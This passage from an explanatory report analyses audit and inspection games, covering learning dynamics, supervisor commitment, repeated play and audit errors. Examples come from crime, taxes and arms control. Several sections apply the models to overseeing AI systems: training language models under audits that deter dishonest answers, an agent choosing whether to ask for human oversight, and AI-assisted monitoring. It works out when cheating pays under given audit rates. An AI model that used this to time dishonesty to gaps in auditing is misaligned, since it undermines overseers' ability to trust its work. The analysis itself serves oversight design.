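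Cycles can persist when models add location and a larger choice of roles. In Perc, Donnay and Helbing's *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013), people interact in space and may be criminals, inspectors, or ordinary citizens who neither commit crimes nor inspect. The three types displace each other in turn and crime keeps recurring when temptation and inspection costs are low or moderate, but criminals take over when both are high.

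### Different ways of learning

Circling forever is a knife-edge case, and small changes in how players learn tip it inwards or outwards.

Machine-learning systems usually learn in steps of a fixed size. In the simplest gradient rule, each player raises the probability of an action by a step size *s* times that action's current advantage, and both players update at the same time. In the running example, every update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, measured as (*h* − 0.8)² + 2(*a* − 0.3)², by 1 + 50*s*². With *s* = 0.01, the distance doubles about every 280 updates until one of the rates hits 0 or 1. Play spirals outward because each step follows a straight line where the loop curves, and so lands slightly outside it. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. If the players take turns instead, so that the supervisor responds to the agent's latest rate, play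 keeps cycling without drifting outward.

Multiplicative weights, a popular rule in learning theory, adds *s* times the advantage to the log-odds of each action. As the step size shrinks to zero, the rule becomes the replicator equations. With simultaneous updates and any fixed step size, it also spirals outwards, for the same geometrical reason.

Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, does better. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Her result also applies to the audit game, although its payoffs don't sum to zero, because doubling the supervisor's payoffs changes none of its choices and makes the two margins, 10*a* − 3 and 8 − 10*h*, those of a zero-sum game. Only the averages settle, though. The agent still alternates between stretches of honesty and stretches of cheating,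 and a supervisor who watched for the change instead of averaging over the whole past could catch it every time.

Smoothed best response does bring the current rates to rest. In this process, each player keeps shifting its rate towards its quantal response, a noisy best response that makes better actions more likely but not certain. This pulls each rate back towards the response, which damps the cycle. The damping weakens as the noise falls, that is, as the precision λ rises. In one trip around the rest point, a disturbance shrinks by more than 99% at λ = 1, about 39% at λ = 10 and about 5% at λ = 100. The steps must also be small enough. At λ = 10, a player who moves more than about 1.2% of the way to its response each time overshoots and sets off a lasting oscillation.

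| Learning rule | Current rates | Long-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in large populations, tiny steps | Circle | Equal to the equilibrium |
| Gradient or multiplicative weights, fixed simultaneous steps | Spiral outwards | Near the equilibrium if steps are small |
| Fictitious play | Jump between 0 and 1 | Converge to the equilibrium |
| Smoothed best response, small steps | Spiral inwards | Converge to the quantal response equilibrium |

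Only one of the rules here has current rates that settle, and they settle at the quantal response equilibrium, not the Nash equilibrium.

Agarwal and colleagues draw a different lesson from the lack of an attractor. They propose that a principal training two language models should keep changing the rewards to hold the models near the honest and unaudited corner, even though it is not an equilibrium. The proposal relies on models adjusting gradually. Cheats are rare near that corner and take time to spread, so the principal has time to change the rewards before there are many.

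### A supervisor who reacts at once

The cycle needs delay on both sides. Kolokoltsov and colleagues remove it on one side, by letting citizens imitate each other while a single inspector sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the best response to it. They also assume rising audit costs. In the earlier example of such costs, the supervisor's best audit rate is one and a half times the rate of dishonesty. Substituting this into the agents' equation gives

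d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(12 − 15*h*)

Honesty now rises whenever it is below 80% and falls whenever it is above, so the equilibrium is dynamically stable. This stability depends on the inspector knowing the crime rate at every moment. A supervisor who has to infer it from a shrinking number of audits will again respond with a delay.

Kolokoltsov and his co-authors then add a social norm that makes breaking the law feel worse when few others do it. With this norm, a society can have more than one stable crime rate.

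Suppose, for instance, that cheating causes a discomfort worth 2.5 as long as fewer than 5% of agents cheat, and that this fades steadily to nothing by the time 10% do. With the same supervisor and a penalty of 10, dishonesty can then settle at either 3.3% or 20%, with a tipping point at 5.7%. If dishonesty is at the lower level and the penalty falls to 7, dishonesty rises only from 3.3% to 4.8%. If the penalty falls just below 6.7, the norm collapses and dishonesty jumps to about 30%. Returning the penalty to 10 then reduces dishonesty only to 20%, and restoring the norm takes a penalty above 20. Two societies with the same laws and the same inspectors can therefore have very different crime rates because of their histories. And if one cut in penalties has little effect, that is poor evidence that the next cut will be harmless.

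### When the last offender disappears

These equations all treat populations as infinitely divisible. In the earlier example with a penalty of 20, dishonesty fell to 0.014% at its lowest, which is less than one person in a population of a thousand. A real population of that size would probably have no cheats left, and if people only copy each other, cheating could never return.

Ishikawa and Fontanari based their answer to the penalty paradox on this observation. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens offended and half the inspectors inspected. An inspector's payoff fell by 1 for each inspection and rose by 4 for each offender caught, so the equilibrium crime rate was 25%. Citizens and inspectors imitated peers with higher payoffs until everyone in each population acted alike. The researchers repeated the simulation 100,000 times for each combination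 of payoffs.

With the gain from crime held fixed, crime died out most often when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Under a high penalty, the loop passes so close to zero crime that random variation can eliminate the remaining offenders. Under a light penalty, the loop passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. Once they all do, offenders lose a little on every crime and slowly disappear.

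The size of the penalty matters here, not just its ratio to the gain. With the penalty fixed at 10, lowering the gain did not reliably eliminate crime. This is because people in the model imitate others with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, measured on the same scale for both populations. A very large penalty therefore makes a punished offender almost certain to reform, while inspectors, whose stakes are tiny by comparison, rarely change their behaviour. If inspectors revised their behaviour at their own pace, perhaps at an annual budget review, the advantage of high penalties might well be smaller.

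When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the starting crime rate decides the outcome, and the penalty and the gain have no effect. This is because a small group of inspectors all settle on the same choice long before the citizens have changed much. If crime starts above the equilibrium rate, inspecting is worthwhile, so all the inspectors do it and crime dies out. If crime starts below that rate, they all stop inspecting, and eventually every citizen commits crime. In simulations with few inspectors, a low starting crime rate did tend to lead to universal crime, although the smallest groups had only two inspectors, which Ishikawa and Fontanari acknowledge is too few for a clear interpretation.

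A single person who experiments can revive an extinct action, which imitation alone can never do. If nobody cheats and nobody audits, the first person to try cheating gains 3, and others copy him. If nobody cheats and everybody audits, the first supervisor to skip an audit saves 1, and others copy her until auditing has collapsed and cheating is profitable again. Every corner is a saddle, so none is a final state once people occasionally experiment. The light-penalty success looks especially fragile, since inspectors keep auditing an entirely honest population only because no colleague has tried skipping an audit.

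If players occasionally experiment with other strategies, crime disappears only for a while before returning. A heavy penalty may help to eliminate it, but can't do much to delay its return, because the first new cheat appears when nobody is auditing and so faces an expected penalty of zero.

Frequent experiments in large populations damp the cycle instead, much as noise does in smoothed best response. If 1% of the people on each side switch actions at random in each unit of time, the running example settles at 80.4% honesty and 30.4% audits, and a disturbance shrinks by about a sixth each cycle. This rest point is again close to the equilibrium that Tsebelis described, and the level of honesty there still barely depends on penalties. Ishikawa and Fontanari have shown that penalties can matter when chance permanently eliminates behaviours, but that result is too narrow to resolve the paradox.

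### Games that do settle

Play settles down when the best responses don't form a cycle. In the earlier game where supervisors profited from clean reports and lost money on catches, honesty with audits and dishonesty without audits were both strict equilibria. Under the replicator equations, both are attractors, and the mixed equilibrium between them is a saddle. If half of the agents are honest at the start, an initial audit rate above about 24% leads to complete honesty, and a lower rate leads to complete dishonesty.

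Antoci, Borghesi and Iannucci (2016), in *Green Licenses and Environmental Corruption*, found that play can either cycle or settle down in the same model, depending on the payoffs. Firms choose whether to comply with environmental rules, and the bureaucrats who license them choose whether to be honest or take bribes. For some payoffs, the two populations circle a mixed equilibrium. For others, they end up with either compliant firms and honest bureaucrats or non-compliant firms and corrupt bureaucrats, depending on where they started. Numerical examples suggest that, in the cases that settle down, higher sanctions on firms and a better chance of exposing corruption enlarge the set of starting points that lead to compliance and honesty. A temporary policy can then have a lasting effect if it moves the populations into that set, whereas no temporary policy can have a lasting effect in the cycling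 game.

Play also settles if the players share interests. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an AI agent that can act on its own or ask, and a human who simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward. Unsafe actions reduce it, and asking or overseeing reduces it by much less.

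A potential game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Two players who each pursue their own reward therefore both push the potential up, and with suitable gradient methods they come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. The audit game can't have a potential function. In one trip round its four cells, the player who moves gains 3, 4, 7 and 1 in turn, so the potential would have to rise by 15 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

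A potential guarantees an equilibrium but not a good one. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. A single decision where acting without oversight is certain to be unsafe has two equilibria. In the safe one, the agent asks and the human oversees. In the bad one, the agent acts alone and the human trusts it, because either precaution is useless without the other. The bad equilibrium is hard to reach, because asking is worthwhile once the chance of oversight exceeds 0.2%, and overseeing is worthwhile once the chance of asking exceeds the same threshold. Players who begin by asking and overseeing about half the time should therefore reach the safe equilibrium.

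Overman and Bayati placed lava in the path of an agent trained to cross a grid without any. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Over ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky decisions and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of them. At safe decisions the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

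This agent has nothing to gain from being unsafe, so the experiments test coordination, not deterrence. Overman and Bayati do allow for small private interests. If each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ, an agent that benefits by switching from asking to acting alone leaves the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 that bound is 400 times κ, so it guarantees little when the agent's private interest is as large as the 3 it gains by cheating in the audit game.

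## What changes if the supervisor can bind itself to an audit rate?

The cycle in the audit game repeats because the supervisor cuts its audits whenever honest agents make them unprofitable. If the supervisor instead announces its audit rate before the agents act and cannot go back on it, the proof that honesty can't be certain no longer applies, because it relied on the supervisor being free to cut its audits. Game theorists call the power to bind oneself like this commitment. The player who has it is called a leader, or a Stackelberg leader, after the economist who studied firms that choose their output before their rivals do.

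### What moving first is worth

The earlier tables left out the harm from undetected dishonesty. A leader cares which response it provokes, so the harm now has to go into the table. Let undetected dishonesty cost the supervisor 5, and let an audit undo that harm. The detection bonus is then still 5, and the payoffs, with the agent's first, are:

| | Supervisor audits | Supervisor does not audit |
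|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent is dishonest** | −7, −1 | 3, −5 |

Without commitment, the mixed equilibrium is the same as before, and the supervisor expects −1 per encounter.

With commitment, the supervisor picks an audit rate *a* knowing how the agent will respond. Below 30% the agent always cheats, and the supervisor gets −5 + 4*a*, which rises from −5 with no audits to nearly −3.8 just under the threshold. Above 30% the agent is always honest, and the supervisor pays only for the audits, so it gets −*a*. Its payoff therefore jumps to about −0.3 at the threshold and then declines, because further audits cost money and deter no more cheating. The best commitment is a rate just over 30%.

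This is almost the same audit rate as without commitment. There, a supervisor that audits 30% of the time meets honest agents in 80% of encounters, with an average payoff of −0.3, and dishonest agents in the other 20%, with an average payoff of −3.8. Its overall average is −1. Commitment eliminates the dishonest encounters, which raises the average to about −0.3.

Von Stengel proves this for any two-by-two game with the same cycle of best responses, provided that the leader prefers compliance to violation at the threshold rate. The leader gains and the follower's payoff stays the same, which for the agent here is 0. Von Stengel also argues that the inspector is the natural leader because the inspectee has a duty to obey the law and can hardly announce publicly that he will break it 20% of the time.

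### The tie at the threshold

At an audit rate of exactly 30%, the agent gets the same payoff from honesty and cheating, so it could choose either. The supervisor gets −0.3 if the agent is honest and −3.8 if it cheats. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee chooses what the inspector prefers. He added that, without this assumption, the inspector can still get as close as he likes to the same payoff by inspecting slightly more often.

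Von Stengel uses the second remark to argue for the first. If the indifferent agent cheated, the supervisor would do better at 30.1%, better still at 30.01%, and so on, with no best rate. An equilibrium requires a best rate, so in equilibrium the agent must be honest at the threshold.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the opposite, that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, half of the applicants for a benefit are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An applicant who falsely claims 2 loses 4 if audited, so lying breaks even at an audit rate of 25%. Each audit costs the principal 1. A correct claim is worth 3 or 4 to the principal, depending on the applicant, and a false claim is worth nothing. Just above 25%, every applicant is truthful and the principal earns almost 1.875 per applicant. At exactly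 25%, the principal earns 0.25 under the worst equilibrium. Policies can come arbitrarily close to 1.875 but never reach it, so Das, Yu and Zhang compute policies that come within a chosen margin of the best value.

In practice, the tie matters less than the supervisor's uncertainty about the agent's gain. A supervisor that believes the gain is 3 and commits to auditing 31% of the time gets −3.76 if the gain is really 3.2, because the agent then always cheats. A rate of 35% would have prevented the cheating, and the extra audits would have reduced the supervisor's payoff by 0.04. A supervisor that is unsure of the gain should therefore audit more often than its estimate requires.

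The same reasoning applies when taxpayers' gains differ. If gains are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the revenue service does best by committing to audit half of all returns. Everyone is then honest, and the service loses 0.5 per return, compared with 1 if it cannot commit.

Deterring every agent is not always worth the extra audits, though. If 99% of agents gain 3 by cheating and the other 1% gain 9, deterring that 1% as well raises the required audit rate from 30% to 90%. The additional audits cost 0.6 per encounter and prevent an average harm of 0.035. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, prove a similar result for firms that score applicants who can fake some of their details. When applicants differ in what they would lose if caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them.

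### Penalties start to save money

Commitment reverses much of what the earlier sections said about payoffs. In this table, the committed supervisor obtains full honesty in every row.

| | Dishonesty without commitment | Loss without commitment | Audit rate with commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Penalty 20 instead of 10 | 20% | 1 | 15% | 0.15 |
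| Audit cost 2 instead of 1 | 40% | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Harm 50 instead of 5 | 2% | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Harm 0.5 instead of 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 |

A heavier penalty now benefits the supervisor. It can audit less often, and no undetected cheating offsets the saving, so doubling the penalty halves its loss. As in Becker's model, the offender responds to a fixed chance of detection, which again favours heavy penalties and few audits. Das and colleagues prove for their larger model that raising penalties or making audits cheaper never hurts the principal or reduces social welfare.

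Once the supervisor has committed to an audit rate, the size of the harm no longer affects how honest the agent is, as long as deterrence is worth the auditing it requires. This is because the supervisor no longer needs the harm as a reason to carry out each audit.

In the last row, an audit costs 1 and prevents only 0.5 of harm, so no individual audit is worth doing. Without commitment, the supervisor never audits and the agent always cheats. Committing to audit 30% of the time costs 0.3 per encounter on average and prevents a loss of 0.5. A manager who judged each audit separately would therefore drop a policy that saves 0.2 per encounter.

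### A leader that wants something to catch

If the harm instead falls on somebody else and the supervisor is paid 5 for every dishonest agent it catches, the best responses and the equilibrium without commitment stay the same. But the supervisor now commits to a different audit rate, just under 30%. At that rate every agent cheats, each audit earns a net 4, and the supervisor gets almost 1.2. Just above 30%, it catches nobody and gets −0.3.

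Without commitment, this supervisor's agents would have been honest 80% of the time. Giving it the power to commit reduces that to zero.

Most supervisors are somewhere in between. Let the supervisor itself bear a harm *D* from each missed offence and receive a reward *r* for each catch, so that its detection bonus is *b* = *D* + *r*. At the threshold rate *g*/*P*, it loses (*g*/*P*)*c* if the agent is honest and gets (*g*/*P*)(*r* − *c*) − (1 − *g*/*P*)*D* if the agent cheats. Honesty is better for the supervisor when

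*D*/*b* > *g*/*P*

The ratio of the harm the supervisor bears to its bonus must therefore exceed the deterrence threshold. In the running example, the bonus is 5, so the harm must be more than 1.5.

Under this condition, raising the supervisor's reward for catches can make everybody cheat. Suppose the supervisor bears a harm of 1 from each undetected violation and receives 1 per catch. The harm it avoids is half of its total gain from a catch, so it commits to an audit rate just over 30% and everybody is honest. If a principal then raises the reward to 4 to encourage enforcement, the harm's share falls to 20%, below the 30% threshold. The supervisor now does better by auditing slightly less, and everybody cheats. Without commitment, the same raise would have reduced dishonesty from 50% to 20%. A principal therefore has to know whether the supervisor responds to agents' behaviour or commits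 to an audit rate in advance before offering rewards for catches.

A heavier penalty can make the supervisor prefer honesty again. At a penalty of 20, the threshold is 15%, which is below the supervisor's 20% share of harm.

A transport company that keeps its fines, as in the Munich example, is exactly on the boundary, because *D*/*b* and *g*/*P* both equal the fare divided by the fine. It therefore gains nothing from being able to commit to an audit rate.

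### Announced inspections in arms control

The theory of leadership developed around treaties. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, observes that inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases. A model in which violations always occur at some positive rate fits this observation poorly. The chapter therefore studies games in which the inspector credibly announces his strategy in advance, to find which strategies deter violations.

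Avenhaus and Okada (1992) state the principle formally in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. Before the game starts, the inspector announces a test procedure that specifies which observations will make him raise an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to behave legally and, if not, how to spread the violation over time. Neither can revise these decisions later. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems work this way. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee behaves legally, even though the inspector's tests sometimes raise false alarms.

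Maschler's original result concerned a limited number of inspections over several days. Von Stengel extends it to inspectees who plan several violations.

In both models the inspectee behaves legally only until the inspections run out. For example, suppose there are two days and one inspection. If a violation succeeds, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the inspectee loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5, because he prefers no violation to a caught one. With or without commitment, the inspector uses his inspection on the first day with probability one third.

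Without commitment, the inspectee violates on the first day with probability two thirds, and the inspector's average loss is two thirds. If the inspector can commit, the inspectee waits on the first day. With probability one third, the inspection takes place that day, and the inspectee then violates on the second day with no risk of being caught. Commitment therefore halves the inspector's average loss to one third. Under commitment the inspector never catches a violation, and violations still occur a third of the time because the treaty allows too few inspections.

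### Tax offices, hospitals and benefit claims

Economists came to commitment through a related problem, in which an agent reports something the principal doesn't know, such as the agent's income, and the principal can pay to check the report. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied the best policy for a principal who can commit. They found that when agents dislike risk, audits should be random and agents who are audited and found truthful should receive a reward.

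That second finding depends on commitment. Without it, such a reward acts as an empty-audit charge and leads to more cheating, but a committed supervisor audits anyway. If the running example gives an agent 1 whenever an audit clears it, the deterrence threshold falls from 30% to about 27%. (With agents who are neutral towards risk the reward still costs the supervisor more than it saves. The case for it rests on the agents' dislike of risk.)

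Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, credit Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde with showing in 1985 that a revenue service that cannot commit to an audit rate cannot achieve full compliance in a game played once. A year later, Reinganum, Wilde and Michael Graetz modelled tax compliance under this condition. In their model, some people with high incomes report low ones, and the service audits some of the low reports. In 1997, Fahad Khalil let the principal design the agent's whole contract as well as the audits. In his model, even the best contract leaves the agent lying some of the time, because otherwise the principal would have no reason to audit.

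Computer scientists have concentrated on calculating the best commitment when there are many things to audit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of checking each record and to a level of punishment. The employee knows both and picks the record that suits him best. For each record, the hospital works out the best policy that would make the employee choose it, and then adopts the best of these policies.

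The best policy is hard to compute because the employee's expected punishment is the product of two things the hospital chooses, the chance of a check and the severity of the punishment. Standard optimisation methods cannot handle the resulting constraints. Blocki and his co-authors found an algorithm that gets as close to the best policy as the hospital likes in a reasonable amount of computing time. They justify assuming commitment with the computer security principle that a system should remain secure when attackers know how it works. By the same reasoning, an audit policy should still deter people who have read it.

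In Blocki and colleagues' model, harsher threatened punishment also lowers the hospital's payoff, even if nobody is ever punished, because fear makes for a bad workplace. This limits Becker's policy. Suppose that in the running example each unit of the penalty *P* lowers the supervisor's payoff by 0.0075 per encounter. Audits and fear together then lower it by 3/*P* + 0.0075*P*. This loss is smallest at a penalty of 20, where it is 0.3. At penalties of 10 and 40 it is 0.375.

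Das and colleagues ask whether a benefits office should fix its audit rates in advance or wait until the claims are in. Their example is an American programme for people with assets below 2,000 dollars. Under their assumptions, waiting brings no advantage over a fixed set of audit rates, even though it would let the office look harder at any bracket with suspiciously many claims. One assumption is that there are so many applicants that no single one can affect the overall pattern of claims.

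### Equal expected penalties with different costs

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the expected penalty, which is the audit rate times the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti build their model around this product. In their example, a loan applicant can raise her score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by inflating her reported assets, at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so she fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1, so she earns the credential. Any other audit rate and penalty with the same product would have the same effect on her.

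The combinations still differ in how much they harm honest people whom an audit wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a social planner prefers the reverse.

This disagreement depends on how harm grows with the penalty. Suppose that 2% of audits of honest agents end in a false accusation. If the harm to the accused is proportional to the penalty, halving the audits and doubling the penalty leaves the total harm unchanged, because half as many people are falsely accused and each suffers twice as much. But losing a career is probably more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of a year's pay. If the harm is instead *P*²/10, where *P* is the penalty, the average harm per encounter rises from 0.06 at a penalty of 10 to 0.12 at a penalty of 20. A supervisor that ignores this harm would choose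 the heaviest penalty the law allows, while a planner who adds it to the cost of audits would choose a penalty of about 22 and audit about 13% of the time.

### Making the promise believable

All of this assumes that the agent believes the announced rate. The agent has reason to doubt it, because a supervisor that meets only honest agents would like to stop auditing. An agent can see whether an audit took place but not the probability behind it, so when there is no audit, it cannot tell whether the supervisor chose at random using the announced rate or simply decided not to audit.

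A supervisor that can't commit to an audit policy can delegate the audits. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee showed in 1989 that a government in this position can do as well as one that can commit, by handing its tax audits to an agency and committing to the agency's contract. A single contract is easier to write down and enforce than a promise about thousands of individual audits. Delegation works only if the contract gives the agency the right incentives and the government doesn't quietly renegotiate it.

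Wagner and Knoepfle mention a simpler arrangement, in which one institution plans the inspections and another carries them out. The planners save nothing by skipping an inspection, and the inspectors do not decide how many there are.

The lottery can also be public. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, or another device with a verifiable probability, that determines whether an inspection takes place in each period. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest drawing a sample of cases to inspect and keeping public, verifiable records of the inspections.

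Such records are much more informative about a supervisor with many agents. If a revenue service promises to audit each of a thousand returns with probability 31%, it should make about 310 audits, and chance will rarely move the total by more than 30. If it secretly audits at 25%, it will make about 250, and anybody who reads the records will notice the shortfall. A supervisor with one agent and ten encounters should make about three audits, and if it makes two, nobody can tell whether it broke its promise.

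### Repetition as a heavier penalty

Repeated encounters can replace a formal promise. They affect the agent's incentives and the supervisor's in separate ways that are easy to confuse.

A lasting relationship gives the agent more to lose. Suppose that each round of employment is worth 1 to the agent, that each round counts for 90% as much as the one before it, and that the supervisor dismisses any agent it catches. Future rounds are then worth 9, so an agent that is caught loses 19 instead of 10, and the deterrence threshold falls from 30% to about 16%. For a more patient agent, who counts each round at 95% of the one before, future rounds are worth 19 and the threshold is about 10%.

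This effect alone does not make the agent more honest, because a supervisor that considers only the current round will audit less in response, as it does with any heavier penalty.

*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) combines this effect with reputations on both sides. In each period, a sender chooses whether to deceive a receiver, who can trust or check. Everybody sees whether the receiver checked, but the sender's action is revealed only if the receiver did so. Detected deception ends the relationship. The sender may be a type who is always honest, and the receiver may be a type who always checks, so each tries to infer the other's type.

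The sender builds a reputation for honesty gradually, through checks that find the truth, but the receiver can lose a reputation for vigilance in a single period. Suppose the receiver gives the sender a 50% chance of being the honest type and expects any other sender to deceive 40% of the time. A check that finds the truth raises his belief to 62.5%, and a period without a check leaves it at 50%. Suppose also that the sender gives the receiver a 20% chance of being the vigilant type, which always checks, and expects any other receiver to check a quarter of the time. One check raises her belief to 50%, but one period without a check lowers it to zero.

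In equilibrium, the receiver checks when his belief in the sender's honesty is low enough, and the sender deceives only when her belief in his vigilance is low enough. Checks therefore become rarer as a sender accumulates clean results, and detected deceptions cluster after bursts of checking. More patience reduces the checking needed. Lukyanov also shows that a public punishment of limited length can support the same behaviour as ending the relationship.

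In this model, the threat of termination can make a strategic sender delay deception, but it cannot make her permanently honest. She earns nothing in an honest period, so when the relationship ends she loses only the chance to deceive later. An agent who earns a wage for honest work has a stronger reason to stay honest.

### Repetition as a reason to keep auditing

If skipping an audit today makes agents expect fewer audits tomorrow, the supervisor has an added reason to audit today. The strength of that reason depends on what would happen if agents stopped expecting audits.

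In the running example, a reputation for auditing doesn't help the supervisor if keeping it requires an audit in every round, because the supervisor then loses 1 per round, the same as in the one-shot equilibrium. Reputation does help if audits reveal dishonesty without undoing the harm. In a single round the supervisor then has no reason to audit, so the agent always cheats and the supervisor loses 5. Suppose instead that the game repeats, that the agent sees every audit, and that a single missed audit convinces it that there will never be another. By skipping an audit, the supervisor saves 1 today but loses 5 in every later round, compared with 1 per round if it keeps auditing. Even a supervisor that values the next round at only a fifth of the present one will keep auditing, and the agent will always be honest.

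Wagner and Knoepfle develop this idea in a model where compliance is a lasting condition, such as the state of a bank's internal controls. The agent's effort affects its chances of achieving and maintaining compliance, but only after a delay, so an agent that has neglected its duties cannot count on fixing everything just before an inspection. The principal can see the agent's condition only by paying for an inspection, and cannot commit to a schedule. Even so, in some equilibria the agent always makes full effort and truthfully reports every lapse.

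The inspections in the best of these equilibria are entirely predictable, despite the rule that audits must take the agent by surprise. When nobody believes the principal's promises, a predictable schedule helps because it lets the agent see when the principal has stopped being vigilant. If an inspection was due on Monday and no inspector came, the agent stops making an effort, whereas with random inspections it could never be sure that the principal had lapsed. The principal keeps to its schedule to avoid this breakdown. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that this mechanism may help to explain why aircraft undergo safety inspections at regular intervals.

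An agent who reports a lapse pays a steady fine until it complies again, and the principal suspends inspections in the meantime. The fine has to be lower for early reports. Otherwise an agent with a lapse would keep quiet and hope to return to compliance before the next inspection.

Wagner and Knoepfle find that a principal who could commit to random inspections would spend less on them than one who inspects predictably. Predictable inspections also work only if violations leave evidence that lasts until the next inspection. If the inspector comes only on Mondays, an agent can cheat on Tuesday without being caught, as long as the evidence is gone by the following Monday.

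Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a supervisor that does not need to commit to an audit rate. A single far-sighted inspector faces a population of short-sighted, boundedly rational would-be offenders. They respond to what has recently worked well for them, so the inspector can steer them through audits alone.

With the imitating agents of the previous section, a supervisor that audits 60% of the time raises honesty from 80% to 99% in about one unit of time. It can then hold honesty there by auditing 30% of the time, at a total loss of about 0.34 per encounter, close to the 0.3 lost by a supervisor with full commitment. A short-sighted supervisor would have cut its audits when honesty passed 80%, and a supervisor with a one-year budget may not have the patience to continue past that point.

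### Offenders who change the offence

Repetition also gives the agent time to adapt. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful practice. The redesigned practice counts as a new violation, which the regulator must detect separately. The model has three kinds of equilibrium, in which the firm complies fully, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning for ever.

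In a simplified version with the running numbers, the probability of detection determines which of these outcomes occurs. A harmful practice earns the firm 3 per round until the regulator detects it, detection costs the firm 10, and a redesign costs 2. If the regulator detects a practice with probability *q* in each round, the practice lasts 1/*q* rounds on average and earns 3/*q*. The firm starts only if 3/*q* is more than 10, so *q* must be below 30%. It redesigns only if 3/*q* is more than 12, so *q* must be below 25%. If *q* is between 25% and 30%, the firm does harm until the regulator catches it and then stops.

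A regulator that raises its detection rate from 5% to 20% therefore handles four times as many cases while the firm does as much harm as before. Jin and colleagues call this congestion and argue that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce it. Only an investment large enough to cross the threshold changes the firm's behaviour. If the firm also uses AI, and its redesign cost falls from 2 to 0.5, the regulator must detect almost 29% of violations per round, instead of 25%, to stop the redesigns. Congestion is worse if people have to review everything the AI flags, because they spend part of their limited time on false alarms.

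## What changes when audits make mistakes?

So far, this report has mostly assumed that an audit reveals exactly what the agent did. Real audits sometimes clear a cheat or accuse someone innocent, and honest agents make mistakes too, such as misreading a tax form. These errors weaken deterrence, but they can also make agents more honest, because they give the supervisor something to find even when nobody is cheating.

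### Three sources of error

Agarwal and colleagues add all three errors to their game in an appendix. The agent now chooses only whether it intends to be honest. With a small probability *e*, the result is the opposite of what it intended, so an honest agent gives a wrong answer and a dishonest one gives a right answer. In an audit, a judge, such as a human or a debate between models, condemns a wrong answer with probability *d*, the detection rate, and a right answer with probability *f*, the false-accusation rate. A condemned agent receives the full penalty whatever it intended.

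Suppose that honest error is 5%, detection 90% and false accusation 10%. An audit of an agent who means to be honest then ends in an adverse verdict with probability

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

For an agent who means to cheat, the probability is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

An audited cheat is therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be punished than an audited honest agent. With perfect audits, the difference was 100 points.

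The assumption that would-be cheats are honest by accident 5% of the time fits a solver who is unsure of the facts better than it fits a tax evader. If only honest agents make mistakes, the difference is 76 points instead of 72, and little else changes.

### Weaker deterrence

The agent's margin for honesty, which was *aP* − *g* with perfect audits, becomes

(1 − 2*e*)(*d* − *f*)*aP* − *g*

With the running values, this is 7.2*a* − 3, so the deterrence threshold rises from 30% to about 42%. For audits to deter at all, the penalty must now exceed 3/0.72, or about 4.2, instead of 3.

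Agarwal and colleagues assume only that the judge condemns bad answers more often than good ones and that agents produce the kind of answer they intend more than half the time. A heavy enough penalty will then always deter cheating, but it can also impose large losses on honest agents. If the judge condemns 55% of bad answers and 45% of good ones, for example, the penalty has to exceed 33. At that threshold, an honest agent loses about 15 per encounter on average, five times what it could gain by cheating.

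Auditing suspicious work more often than other work restores much of the deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues consider an auditor that flags doubtful answers for the judge, who also reviews some unflagged ones at random. The factor *a*(*d* − *f*) in the margin then becomes the judge's review rate for bad answers times *d*, minus the review rate for good answers times *f*. If the judge reviews 60% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones, the margin is 1.7 and the agent is honest. With honest agents, the judge reviews only about 22% of all answers, roughly half the share required with random audits. This assumes that the judge is as accurate on flagged answers as on others. But if the auditor flags the wrong answers and the judge reviews 5% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones, cheating slightly reduces the expected penalty.

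### Why more agents intend to be honest

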